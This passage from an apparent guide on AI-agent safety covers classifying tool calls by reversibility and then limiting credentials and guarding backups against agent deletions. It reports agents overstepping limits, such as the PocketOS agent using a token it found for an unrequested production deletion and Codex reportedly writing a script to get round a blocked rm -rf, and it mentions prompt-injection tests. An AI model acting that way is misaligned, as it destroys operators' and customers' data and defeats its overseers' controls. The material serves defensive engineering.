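If a call has several effects, the worst one sets its class. Deliberately sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can later delete the message. But if a program automatically alerts people that someone has edited a document, Waghmare and Sufi ignore the alert and classify the edit by whether the agent can reverse it. They admit that this boundary needs clearer guidance. Unclassified tools count as R4.

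The classes don't measure harm, so an operator has to judge the size of the possible loss separately. Sending a customer an email with a spelling mistake is R4 but trivial, while deleting the whole customer table may be only R3 yet close the shop for a day.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 servers (programs that offer tools to agents). They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. Of the 203 tools with some effect, 57% were irreversible and only 15% exactly restorable. These are draft labels for a chosen set of servers, so they don't measure how often agents in use do irreversible things. But agents do seem to be making more changes than they used to. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which tools that modify something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use between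 November 2024 and February 2026.

### The shop's six tools

To classify a tool, the shop can list every lasting effect of a successful call, check the three conditions for each effect, and take the worst result as the tool's base class. It can then write rules for particular forms of the call. Waghmare and Sufi's program reads a call's arguments (the values the model has filled in) and applies the first rule that matches, or keeps the base class if none does.

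They advise basing each rule on a form known to be safe, not on the absence of a form known to be dangerous. A database command that begins with SELECT, for example, normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data, so checking the first word is not enough to establish that the command is safe.

| Tool | Base class | Form of the call | Class of that form |
|---|---|---|---|
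| `read_customer` | R0 | Also saves the result to a public web page | R4 |
| `edit_note` | R4 | Harness has saved the old note, and only staff can see notes | R1 |
| `delete_customer` | R4 | Record unchanged since the last backup | R3 |
| | | `mode="archive"`, which only hides the record | R1 |
| `issue_refund` | R3 | `method="store_credit"`, not usable until the next day | R2 |
| `send_email` | R4 | Every recipient is on the staff list | R2 |
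| | | `save_as_draft=true` | R1 |
| `replace_access_key` | R3 | Also sends the new key to an outside address | R4 |

**Reading a record** changes nothing, but the agent could later leak what it read. If the shop added a tool for opening web pages, an agent that had read a customer's record could put the customer's details in the address it requests, which would send them to whoever runs the website. Waghmare and Sufi therefore raise a call to R4 if it could send data out and the agent has already read data, unless every destination is on an approved list.

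They tried this stricter rule on recordings of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in tests where text was planted to make the agent act for an attacker. They could link the result to a particular call in 29 successful attacks. A simple rule that treated reads as safe and writes as risky would have paused that call in 18 attacks, and the stricter rule would have paused it in all 29. The stricter rule caught the other 11 because it treated opening a web page as a possible leak.

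**Editing a note** starts at R4 because the agent may overwrite text that an employee wrote after 02:00. If the harness saves the old note first and the agent can write it back, the edit becomes R1. The harness must confirm that the save worked before making the edit, and if the save failed, the edit stays at R4. A saved copy doesn't help if customers can see the notes on their account page.

**Deleting a customer** is R4 for much the same reason. If the record hasn't changed since the last backup, an employee can copy it back, which makes the deletion R3. Hiding the record instead of removing it is R1, a lower class than an unprotected edit of a note, as long as hiding it doesn't trigger anything else, such as an automatic email or a failed login when the customer next visits.

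A refund to a card is R3 because the shop can only undo it by asking the customer to pay the money back. Store credit is easier to cancel until the customer spends it, so a one-day delay before it can be used gives the shop time to cancel a mistake. Card refunds of €5 and €5,000 are both R3 because the class doesn't depend on the amount, so the shop needs a separate limit on refund size.

An email to a customer is R4. Staff are not outsiders, so an internal email can be R2 if the shop accepts a correction as good enough. The rule has to check that every address, including any in Bcc, is on the staff list, because a rule that checked for customers' addresses instead would let through any address it didn't recognise.

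Replacing an access key is R3 because Waghmare and Sufi put all changes to access and credentials there. This is sometimes too strict. If the tool created a second key and left the first working, the agent could undo the call by deleting the new key. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that R3 mixes actions that need a person's help with actions they placed there by category.

### Fewer classes, or a score

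Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: idempotent, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They use "idempotent" for actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, but engineers normally use it for actions that have no further effect when repeated. Deleting a record is idempotent in the usual sense because there is nothing left to delete the second time, but the first deletion can still do harm.

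Two results follow from the definitions of the four classes when a user changes a request halfway through. If the agent has already done something compensable that conflicts with the new request, someone has to bear the cost of compensating for it. If the conflicting action is irreversible, nobody can fully satisfy the new request. A cleverer model can't remove the cost afterwards, so the shop has to change its tools, for example by adding an archive mode.

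Zhai and colleagues also define a *reversibility ratio*, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible:

ρ = (idempotent tools + reversible tools) / all tools

They derive from this that a run of n actions will contain on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with unavoidable costs. The derivation holds only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. With note-saving in place but no archive mode, two of the shop's six tools count as idempotent or reversible, so ρ is one third. The formula would then predict at least 333 such actions in a day of 500 calls, although most of the shop's calls are harmless reads.

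The experiments used simulated tools and one main model, DeepSeek-V3. In one test, the user changed the request partway through, and the agent compensated for all its earlier actions and started again. A second model graded the results at 3.93 out of 5 when all the tools were reversible, and at 2.67 when the ratio of reversible tools was 0.25. Irreversibility may not account for the whole drop, because some restarted runs reached the step limit before finishing. Agents that knew the final request from the start had a smaller drop, from 3.89 to 3.36.

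Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, replace classes with a score from 0 to 1. Before the agent acts, their program looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed action. It relies on a table in which a person has recorded how each tool can be undone, with a weight w for confidence in each entry:

- An exact inverse scores w.
- An action that can be undone only under some condition scores w if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.
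- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for something like a cancellation fee.
- Using up something irreplaceable scores 0, and so does any effect on the outside world, such as a sent message.

A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. Suppose an agent wants to change a booking, with w = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10. The score is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the program allows the call. With a loss of 0.20, the score is 0.76, and the program blocks it. If the plan also includes an email to the customer, the score is 0. One drawback of this method is that ten bookings that each carry a fee score the same as one.

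The score behaves much like a class, although it looks more precise. Among 979 plans that the program approved, Kang and colleagues found only four different values: 1.000, 0.990, 0.855 and 0.810. Where the threshold falls among these values matters a great deal. In one set of recorded airline decisions where the program had found at least one way back, 36.6% had an option scoring 0.80 or more, and 17.6% had one scoring 0.85 or more.

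Kang and colleagues tried the program with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and industry, compared with the same models running without the program. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on retail tasks. The program mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations in the retail tasks because they had effects outside the system, although customers often ask for these actions.

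A further test makes it doubtful that searching for a way to undo actions produced the airline gains. For one model, Kang and colleagues limited the program to exact inverses. The airline's table had none, so the program refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program, so refusing may have helped as much as the scoring. Kang and colleagues point out that neither figure measures prevented harm.

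The schemes disagree most clearly about email:

| Action | Waghmare and Sufi | Zhai and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a record | R0 | Idempotent | No score needed |
| Make a change that has an exact inverse | R1 | Reversible | w, at most 1 |
| Book a ticket, cancellable for a fee | R2 | Compensable | Between 0 and 1 |
| Send an email | R4 | Compensable | 0 |
| Delete the only copy of some data | R4 | Irreversible | 0 |

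Zhai and colleagues count an email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. A correction is enough if the email invited people to an indoor dinner and the plan has changed to a barbecue, but it can't undo the disclosure of another customer's address. An operator who has to pick one class for the email tool should choose R4, since the tool can send either kind of message.

An operator needs more than one scale to classify an action. Trofimov and Novikov separate five properties, including whether an action has an inverse, whether it is safe to repeat, and whether its order relative to other actions matters. Additions to a stock count give the same total in any order, but accidentally repeating one makes the total wrong. An operator therefore can't tell from an action's reversibility class alone whether a harness can safely retry the call.

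### The labels that come with a tool

Many tools already come with labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard through which agents find and call tools, lets server developers attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post, software should assume the worst about any missing hint. It should also distrust hints from unknown servers, because a developer can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

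None of the four hints covers whether anyone can undo the action. The post advises authors to mark a tool as non-destructive if it only adds things. An honest author could therefore mark `send_email` as non-destructive, since sending only adds a message. Software that warned users only about destructive tools would then send the email without a warning.

Waghmare and Sufi measured how much the hints miss by converting them into classes and comparing those with their own labels. Read-only tools became R0, and other open-world tools became R4. Among the remaining tools, destructive ones became R3 and non-destructive ones R1. No combination of hints gives R2. They could compare 481 of their 536 tools. The converted class differed from their label for 118 of these, and was higher for 85 and lower for 33.

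The agreement on three quarters of the tools comes mostly from tools with no effect, which account for 280 of the 363 matches. Among the 178 tools that Waghmare and Sufi classed as having some effect, the hints led to the same class for only 83 (47%). They led to a lower class for 25 of the 98 irreversible tools, including ten that their authors had marked as read-only.

A hint can also be accurate without helping to sort actions by reversibility. *Tool Annotations*, documentation from the sales-software company Outreach, marks all of the company's tools as open-world because they reach Outreach's own servers. Under the conversion, every Outreach tool that changes anything would be R4, even if the change is easy to reverse.

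Many tools have no hints to convert. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, picked 400 servers at random and got 195 of them to run. Those 195 servers had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints, and each server had hints on all of its tools or on none. Trofimov and Novikov found that hints were widely used among 98,291 tools on servers that run remotely. Afsar sampled programs that users install on their own computers, which may explain the difference. Trofimov and Novikov also conclude that, even when a tool has hints, the four fields can't fully express any of the information a harness would need to prevent the failures they describe, such as how to compensate for an effect.

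The hints also apply to the whole tool, but a call to `delete_customer` can fall anywhere from R1 to R4 depending on its arguments. *SEP-1862* (2025), a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub, would let a server supply different hints for different arguments.

### Trying the undo

An R1 label is a claim that some recovery procedure works, so people can test it. Waghmare and Sufi did this with text files. They simulated an agent's edit, in some cases simulated a colleague's later edit, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

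| Later edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 | Original restored, 4 of 4 |
| In another paragraph | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Agent's edit removed and later work kept, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Later work erased, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 | Left for a person, 4 of 4 |

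A *three-way merge* compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current version. It can then identify and remove only the agent's changes, provided they don't overlap with anyone else's. Restoring the whole file always erased any later work. It returned the file exactly to its original state each time, so a test that checked only for the original text would have passed despite the loss.

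A less obvious failure involved Git, a program that developers use to track versions of code. Waghmare and Sufi had given the label R1 to saving a new version because a standard command undoes it. The command worked in ordinary cases. When the developer was in the middle of combining two lines of work, however, it restored the files but lost the markers recording that the combination was unfinished. If a colleague had saved another version after the agent, going back one version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file survived on the disk.

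In SQLite, a small database program, the undo for creating a table is to delete it. This left an empty internal table behind if the new table had numbered its rows automatically. Deleting the table also erased any rows somebody had added in the meantime, and the database looked just as it had before the agent acted. For changes to existing rows, the undo was to save the old values and write them back only if the row was still as the agent had left it. This preserved later work in every test.

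Whether closing a browser tab can be undone can depend on details that the agent never sees. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a form, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Chromium and Firefox brought back unsaved plain text, but Safari did not. All three lost text typed into an editor with formatting. If the page itself had saved each keystroke on the computer, the text came back in all three. Waghmare and Sufi ran Safari differently from the others, so the browser may not be the only cause of the difference. An agent makes the same call to close the tab in each case, so a single label for that call, whether "reversible" or "irreversible", will sometimes be wrong.

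### Who decides on the class

tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* objects that reversibility is a property of the system in which an action lands, not of the action. The shop's own tools bear this out, since adding an archive mode moves a deletion from R4 to R1. A public list of classes therefore can't settle what another company's agent may do. It can give the company a starting point, and Waghmare and Sufi let each operator raise or lower a class for a stated reason. The one exception is disclosure, which no operator can lower while the call still discloses something.

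People can also disagree about the same tool in the same system. Sufi reviewed 150 of the draft labels and gave a class to 148 of them. Only 75 of these matched the draft, while 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The review included every tool labelled R1 or R2, so the result is not an error rate for the whole list. The disagreements were concentrated in the middle of the scale:

| Draft label | Tools given a class in the review | Same class |
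|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

Sufi raised 30 of the 31 "restorable" tools to a higher class. Disagreements across the review were about, among other things, whether an outsider might have seen the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count recoveries that might fail. The shop would face the same questions. Two employees who make different assumptions about whether customers can see notes will put `edit_note` in different classes, so the shop should record the assumption next to the label.

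The review is weak evidence that either set of labels is right. Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, approved in batches the classes that an AI system had proposed for 139 of the 148 tools. AI systems had also helped draft the original labels. At least one proposal was wrong. It rated a browser's search tool R0, although the tool could write its results to a file. Language models can also be too cautious. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) used them to label MCP tools and reports that they marked some reversible actions as destructive.

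Waghmare and Sufi tested recovery using made-up files and databases on their own computers and chose cases to check particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They never tested simultaneous changes. Their classifier gave the expected answer in all 738 checks of its rules, but the expected answers came from the same rules. Nobody has yet measured whether using the classes reduces harm in a working business.

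The shop can still run the useful part of the exercise on its own system. For each tool labelled R1, it can use the tool to make a change on a test copy, have an employee make another change, and then try to undo the first. It should also check whether the agent's login can delete the saved version, because one mistake could then remove both the note and the saved version that justified the R1 label.

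## Keeping copies and credentials out of the model's reach

An operator can keep one mistake from affecting both the data and its backups by limiting the agent's *credentials* (the passwords, keys and tokens a program uses to prove what it may do) and storing the backups where none of those credentials work. In April 2026, a small company called PocketOS lost its database, and for a while its backups, because one misplaced credential could delete both.

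### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its live database on a *volume*, a virtual disk rented from the hosting company Railway. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

On Friday 24 April, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's *staging* environment, where engineers try out changes before they go into *production*, the live system. The agent found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. To do that it needed a token, a string of characters that Railway accepts in place of a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web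 domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` command for the volume that held the production database, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost the database and its backups.

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken a rule against running destructive commands nobody had requested. Crane calls the reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the command, because a model generates such text afterwards from the conversation so far. Crane says the rule the agent cited matches both Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own.

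The newest backup that PocketOS could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The online shop would face the same mismatch after loading its 02:00 copy.

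Reports differ on how much PocketOS lost. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in that organisation's incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. Crane's "30+ hours" was the time between the deletion and his post, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps in the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that on 27 April he announced Railway had recovered the data. PocketOS went about three days without its recent records, but Railway seems to have recovered the whole database. The deletion date of 24 April is better supported than some coverage suggests, since the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives it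 and Crane wrote his post on the Saturday.

*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, gives Railway's version, which differs from Crane's on the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quotes the line "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab says the command made the backups look unavailable on the customer's dashboard, and that Railway also keeps copies offsite in case it loses a data centre. These accounts can both be true, since PocketOS could neither see nor restore a recent backup but Railway could.

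Customers could not have counted on that recovery. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion by this command was immediate and permanent.

The two men also disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one confined to a single project and environment, and says that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. He concedes that Railway's page for creating tokens didn't make the choice clear. But most of the limits he describes restrict where a token works, not which commands it can give. If PocketOS needed the token for the domains of its live service, even a token confined to production might have been able to delete the production volume.

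Railway has since changed the command so that a deleted volume stays recoverable for 48 hours, as it already did when a person deleted it from the dashboard. Railway also delays deleting the backups. Railway (2026) announced the delay on 1 May, explaining that an "overeager agent" could no longer wipe out data with one request. Abdelwahab also promised to review how customers choose a token. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic.

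### One credential for one job

Suppose the shop's harness uses a single database login that can do anything. A fault in `edit_note`, the least dangerous tool that changes anything, could then empty the customer table. If each tool has its own credential, limited to that tool's job, the database refuses any other operation, whatever led the model to attempt it.

| Tool | What its credential should permit | A test call that should fail |
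|---|---|---|
| `read_customer` | Reading customer records | Changing an address |
| `edit_note` | Changing a note and adding the old text to a history | Deleting from that history |
| `delete_customer` | Marking a record as archived | Removing the record |
| `issue_refund` | Refunding an existing payment | Paying a new recipient |
| `send_email` | Sending from the support address | Deleting sent mail |
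| `replace_access_key` | Creating a second key | Revoking the key in use |

An engineer can use the last column to find missing limits. She makes each call on a test system, using credentials with the same permissions as the agent's. If a call succeeds, the credential is too broad. She can also look for warning signs, such as the same key in the settings of two programs or a staging login that shows real customers.

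The shop needs a second set for staging, which makes twelve credentials to issue, store and renew. If someone forgets to renew a tool's key, the tool stops working. When a service doesn't offer narrow enough keys, the shop can write a small program that holds the broad key and passes on only certain requests. PocketOS could have put its token behind such a program and had it accept only commands about domains.

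Where credentials are stored also matters. The shop's support agent never sees its keys, because the harness attaches them to each call. But a coding agent on an engineer's laptop can usually read any file the engineer can, including one that contains a forgotten production token. The shop should therefore search for credentials on its engineers' machines as well as the support agent's.

Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through Railway's own MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens after a browser login and stores none on disk. With that setup, the token the agent found would not have been there. The shop's agent deleted 400 real customers using a predefined set of six tools, so Abdelwahab goes too far when he adds that such a set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

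Blocking dangerous commands by name is weaker than using a login without permission to delete, because a filter has to recognise every way of phrasing a deletion. In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, the founder of DataTalks.Club, an online school that lost its own database, recalls reading a social-media post about a user who stopped Codex from running `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders. Codex then wrote a short program that did the same thing. The story is second-hand, but it fits OpenAI's finding that its models sometimes look for ways round obstacles.

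The same problem can arise with ordinary files. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports that in September 2026 Claude Code deleted 48,218 of a developer's live files in 103 seconds. The developer had told it to copy some files, repair the copies and leave the originals alone. The only source is his Reddit post, which has since been deleted.

InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) explains how the agent reached the originals anyway. The test copy contained 614 *junctions*, entries that look like folders but lead to folders elsewhere on the computer. These junctions led to the live folders. While clearing out the copy, the agent followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 were meant to be deleted.

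An instruction to stay inside the copy was no protection, because the agent was deleting from folders that appeared to be inside it. The developer could have run the agent under a separate Windows account that could read the originals but not change them. Windows checks permissions on the real file, so it would have blocked the deletions whichever path the agent used. The account takes a few minutes to set up and causes some annoyance whenever the agent needs a file it can't access.

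### Backups under a separate account

The developer who lost 48,000 files kept earlier versions in Git, but on the same disk. According to InternetUA, Git's list of file names survived, but the saved contents and history did not. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised him for having no remote copy.

DataTalks.Club nearly lost two and a half years of students' work for a similar reason. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to set up a second website on the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS). He used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a *state file* listing everything it manages. The file was still on his old laptop, so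 Terraform had no record of the existing systems on his new one and started building a duplicate of everything.

Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it over the new one. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, and Grigorev let it go ahead. That file now described the live course platform. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake caused the duplicates, but the later swap of state files made the command target production.

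AWS had backed up the database every night at 02:00. Grigorev looked for the latest backup and found that AWS had deleted it along with the database. He moved to a support plan that added about 10% to his bill, and AWS found a copy that he couldn't see. AWS took 24 hours to make the copy available to him.

Backups should be kept in an account for which the agent has no credentials. If the shop's production server sends its backups there, it must hold a key to the backup store, and whoever controls the server can use that key. It is safer for a program in the backup account to log in to the database with read-only permission and fetch a copy. If the server has to send the backups itself, its key should allow it to add copies but not overwrite or delete them. If the backups are encrypted, the decryption key must also be out of the agent's reach, because losing it is as bad as losing the backups.

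Copying changes automatically is not enough, because deletions get copied too. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud, with no agent involved, mistakenly deleted the systems of a fund with $124 billion under management. Duplicates in other regions didn't prevent the loss, but the fund recovered from a backup at another company. A second account with the same provider would protect against an agent holding the first account's keys, but perhaps not against a mistake by the provider.

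William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had better luck with a synchronised folder in November 2026. He asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes, and it deleted a year of notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that he recovered them through the file-storage service Dropbox. Synchronising alone would have removed the files from his other devices too, but Dropbox also keeps old versions on its own servers. Cross (2026) points out in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that Claude had no access to these versions. An agent that could log in to his Dropbox account might have had access to them.

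For the shop, a second account means paying for storage and perhaps a day of an engineer's time. The shop also has to guard a second full copy of its customers' details, and if a customer asks it to erase her data, the data will stay in the backups until they expire. Grigorev now exports his backups to storage that Terraform doesn't manage, but he kept them in the same AWS account because he found a second one too much work for one person. The backups would survive another `terraform destroy`, but an agent with administrator rights over the account could still delete them.

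An operator can usually tell without running a test when backups are not kept separate from the database. If one login opens a dashboard that shows both, whoever has that login can probably delete both.

### Refusing a deletion, or delaying it

*Deletion protection* is a setting that prevents a service from deleting something until someone turns the setting off. It stops a command like `terraform destroy` from deleting a database. Grigorev has now turned it on in both Terraform and AWS, but acknowledges that anyone with enough permission can turn it off again. An agent might do so to finish its task, so its credential should not include permission to change the setting. The drawback is mostly inconvenience, because engineers who create and remove test systems all day have to unlock each one before removing it, and any they forget keep costing money.

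With delayed deletion, the command appears to succeed, but the service keeps the data for a while. Railway's 48-hour delay would have let PocketOS itself undo the mistake in minutes. The operator pays for the storage in the meantime and has to notice the deletion before the delay ends. If an agent deletes the shop's database volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the delay ends at 17:00 on Sunday, and an employee who comes in at 09:00 on Monday is 16 hours too late. Someone would probably notice that deletion because the website would be down, but a deleted archive of old invoices could easily go unnoticed, so the service should also message a person whenever it schedules a deletion.

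The delay covers only what the service itself deletes. One Railway customer accidentally ran a command inside a database that removed all its tables, and asked in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* for the same kind of recovery PocketOS had received. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios". PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume, which Railway manages, and Railway keeps a snapshot for such cases. The customer's command had removed the tables but left the volume in place.

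The shop's `delete_customer` removes rows inside the database, so neither protection on the database nor a 48-hour delay on the volume would help with 400 missing rows. Archive mode gives rows the same kind of protection, and a separate program, using a login the agent doesn't have, can permanently delete archived records after 30 days.

An engineer can easily test both settings by creating an empty database configured the same way as the real one and trying to delete it with credentials like the agent's. If the deletion succeeds and she can't restore the database, the real one is unprotected too. She should test every way the service allows deletion, because Railway's dashboard delayed deletions long before its programming interface did.

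### How much work is lost, and for how long

The *recovery point* is the moment to which a restore returns the data, and everything entered after it is lost. Engineers often set a target for the longest period of data they will accept losing. With one copy a night, that period can reach 24 hours, or 480 orders at the shop's rate of 20 an hour. With a copy every 15 minutes, the shop loses at most 5 orders.

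For the deletion at 15:00, this cuts the loss from 260 orders to at most 5 if the staff notice at once. If they don't, the newest copies also lack the 400 customers, and the staff have to restore the last copy made before the mistake.

| What the staff do | One copy a night | A copy every 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at 15:00 and replace the whole database | 260 orders lost | At most 5 orders lost |
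| Notice at 17:00 and replace the whole database | 300 orders lost | At most 45 orders lost |
| Notice at 17:00 and copy back only the 400 records | No orders lost, but 13 hours of changes to those records | No orders lost, but up to 15 minutes of changes to those records |

The 45 orders are the 40 placed between 15:00 and 17:00 plus the 5 from before the deletion. The shop must also keep its copies long enough to recover from mistakes discovered late. It makes 96 copies a day, so it might keep all of them for two days and one from each night for a month. A mistake found after three weeks would then still be recoverable. The shop also needs an alert for failed copies, because a single missed copy doubles the possible loss to 10 orders.

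Frequent copying uses storage and puts extra load on the database. If the database takes up 2 gigabytes, 96 full copies a day take up 192 gigabytes. Saving only the changes takes much less space. Railway's documentation describes an option that continuously archives the database's log, which brings data loss close to zero as long as the log is in storage the agent can't delete.

The *recovery time* is how long the system is out of action. If the staff need 10 minutes to work out what happened, 5 to decide on a restore, 20 to load the copy and 10 to check it, the checkout is closed for 45 minutes and the shop misses about 15 orders. With copies every 15 minutes, that is three times as many orders as the shop could lose because the copy is out of date. The shop would gain more by speeding up the restore than by copying every 5 minutes.

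In real incidents, recovery has taken much longer, mainly because the victims depended on their providers. Grigorev waited 24 hours for AWS, and the shop would have lost 480 orders in that time. Crane waited about three days for Railway. An operator with its own copy doesn't have to wait for a provider's investigation.

### Rehearsing the restore

A backup can fail for months without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it until something goes wrong. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, discovered this on 31 January 2017. According to its published review, an engineer repairing a standby database meant to empty the data folder on the standby server but ran the command on the live one. He stopped it within a second or two, but by then it had deleted most of the roughly 300 gigabytes of data.

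GitLab then went through its backups. The daily export had been failing because the export program was the wrong version for the database, so the storage meant for the exports was empty, and the mail system had rejected the messages warning of the failures. The company had never switched on disk snapshots for its database servers. It recovered using a snapshot that an engineer had happened to take for a test about six hours earlier. The site was down for around 18 hours, largely because the snapshot had to be copied from slow disks. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which by its estimate affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts.

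A restore rehearsal would have exposed both the empty storage and the slow disks. Grigorev now runs one every night. AWS makes its backup at 02:00, and at about 03:00 a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program checks that it can count the rows in one table, then shuts the database down but keeps it until the next night, so that a day-old replacement is always ready to start.

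Storage is the main running cost. The check is weak because a counting query can succeed on a database that lacks last week's data. The shop could compare the time of the newest order in the restored copy with the time of the backup, and compare the copy's daily order counts for the past seven days with those in the live system.

Rehearsals also teach staff rules they would otherwise discover during an emergency. According to Railway's documentation, restoring a backup removes all newer ones, and a backup can be restored only into the project and environment it came from. An employee who restores Monday's backup by mistake therefore can't switch to Tuesday's, although Railway keeps the previous volume. An easy way to check whether a company rehearses is to ask when its last successful restore took place and how many minutes it took.

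A failed backup probably also contributed to a loss that newspapers first attributed to an AI agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, citing unnamed sources, reported that an agent on a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) repeated the claim in English in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. Days later the broadcaster, TV4, said its investigation had found human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

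TV4's account is the better supported of the two because it comes from a named executive and is no more flattering to the people involved. The raw footage survived, but the series needed a new edit, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The company could recreate everything it had lost, but recovery would take months.

### Model, access or operator

People who have lost data to an agent disagree about who was at fault. Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He had paid for what was then Anthropic's most capable model and written explicit safety rules, so he rejects the usual reply that he should have used a better model. He wants providers to offer tokens limited to specific commands and to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone.

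Others put at least some of the blame on Crane. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly attributes the loss to a decision to give an agent access to production. By Crane's account, nobody made that decision. The agent was working in staging and reached production through a token left in a file. When sungkhum raised the case on Railway's forum, in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, one reply was that anyone who doesn't leave a production key in a random file should be fine. Another was that more limited keys would be nice.

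Grigorev blames himself. He had switched off the agent's permission checks and, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, rejected its advice to keep the two websites separate. He told Rootly that the real fault was a process that let the agent reach production at all.

| Deletion | What made it possible | What brought the data back |
|---|---|---|
| GitLab, 2017 (by a person) | A login to both the live and the standby server | A snapshot that someone had taken for a test |
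| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Terraform's control of the live system | A copy that AWS still held |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token made for managing domains | A copy that Railway still held |
| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Junctions from the test copy to live files | No remote copy to restore |
| Baude's notes, November 2026 | Write access to his documents | Dropbox's version history |

GitLab's engineer deleted the company's database without a language model, and he did most of the damage faster than PocketOS's agent did. Whenever data was recovered, it came from a copy that the deletion hadn't reached, and in two cases the victim hadn't known the copy existed. This supports Grigorev's view. Whether a deletion becomes a lasting loss depends on access and backups, which the operator and the provider control, and hardly at all on whether a person or a model typed the command.

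This doesn't excuse the model's behaviour. GitLab's engineer confused two servers he was authorised to work on, whereas PocketOS's agent searched for a credential it hadn't been given and used it for a deletion nobody had requested. An employee who did that would be in serious trouble, and a company is entitled to expect better from a product it pays for. Developers can make such behaviour rarer, and measured rates vary widely between models, but no developer can promise that it won't happen.

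Providers have a special responsibility because their default settings apply even to customers who never read the documentation. Railway already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion made on its dashboard. It had no good reason to allow less time for deletions made by a program, and one change to the default now protects all its customers. Crane could have kept a recent copy outside Railway, which would have cut the disruption from three days to about an hour.

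These few cases became public mostly through the victims' own accounts, and they can't show how often agents cause such losses. They do suggest that an operator should spend money on a separate backup first. It costs the shop a few euros a month and also protects against careless engineers, faulty scripts and the provider's mistakes.

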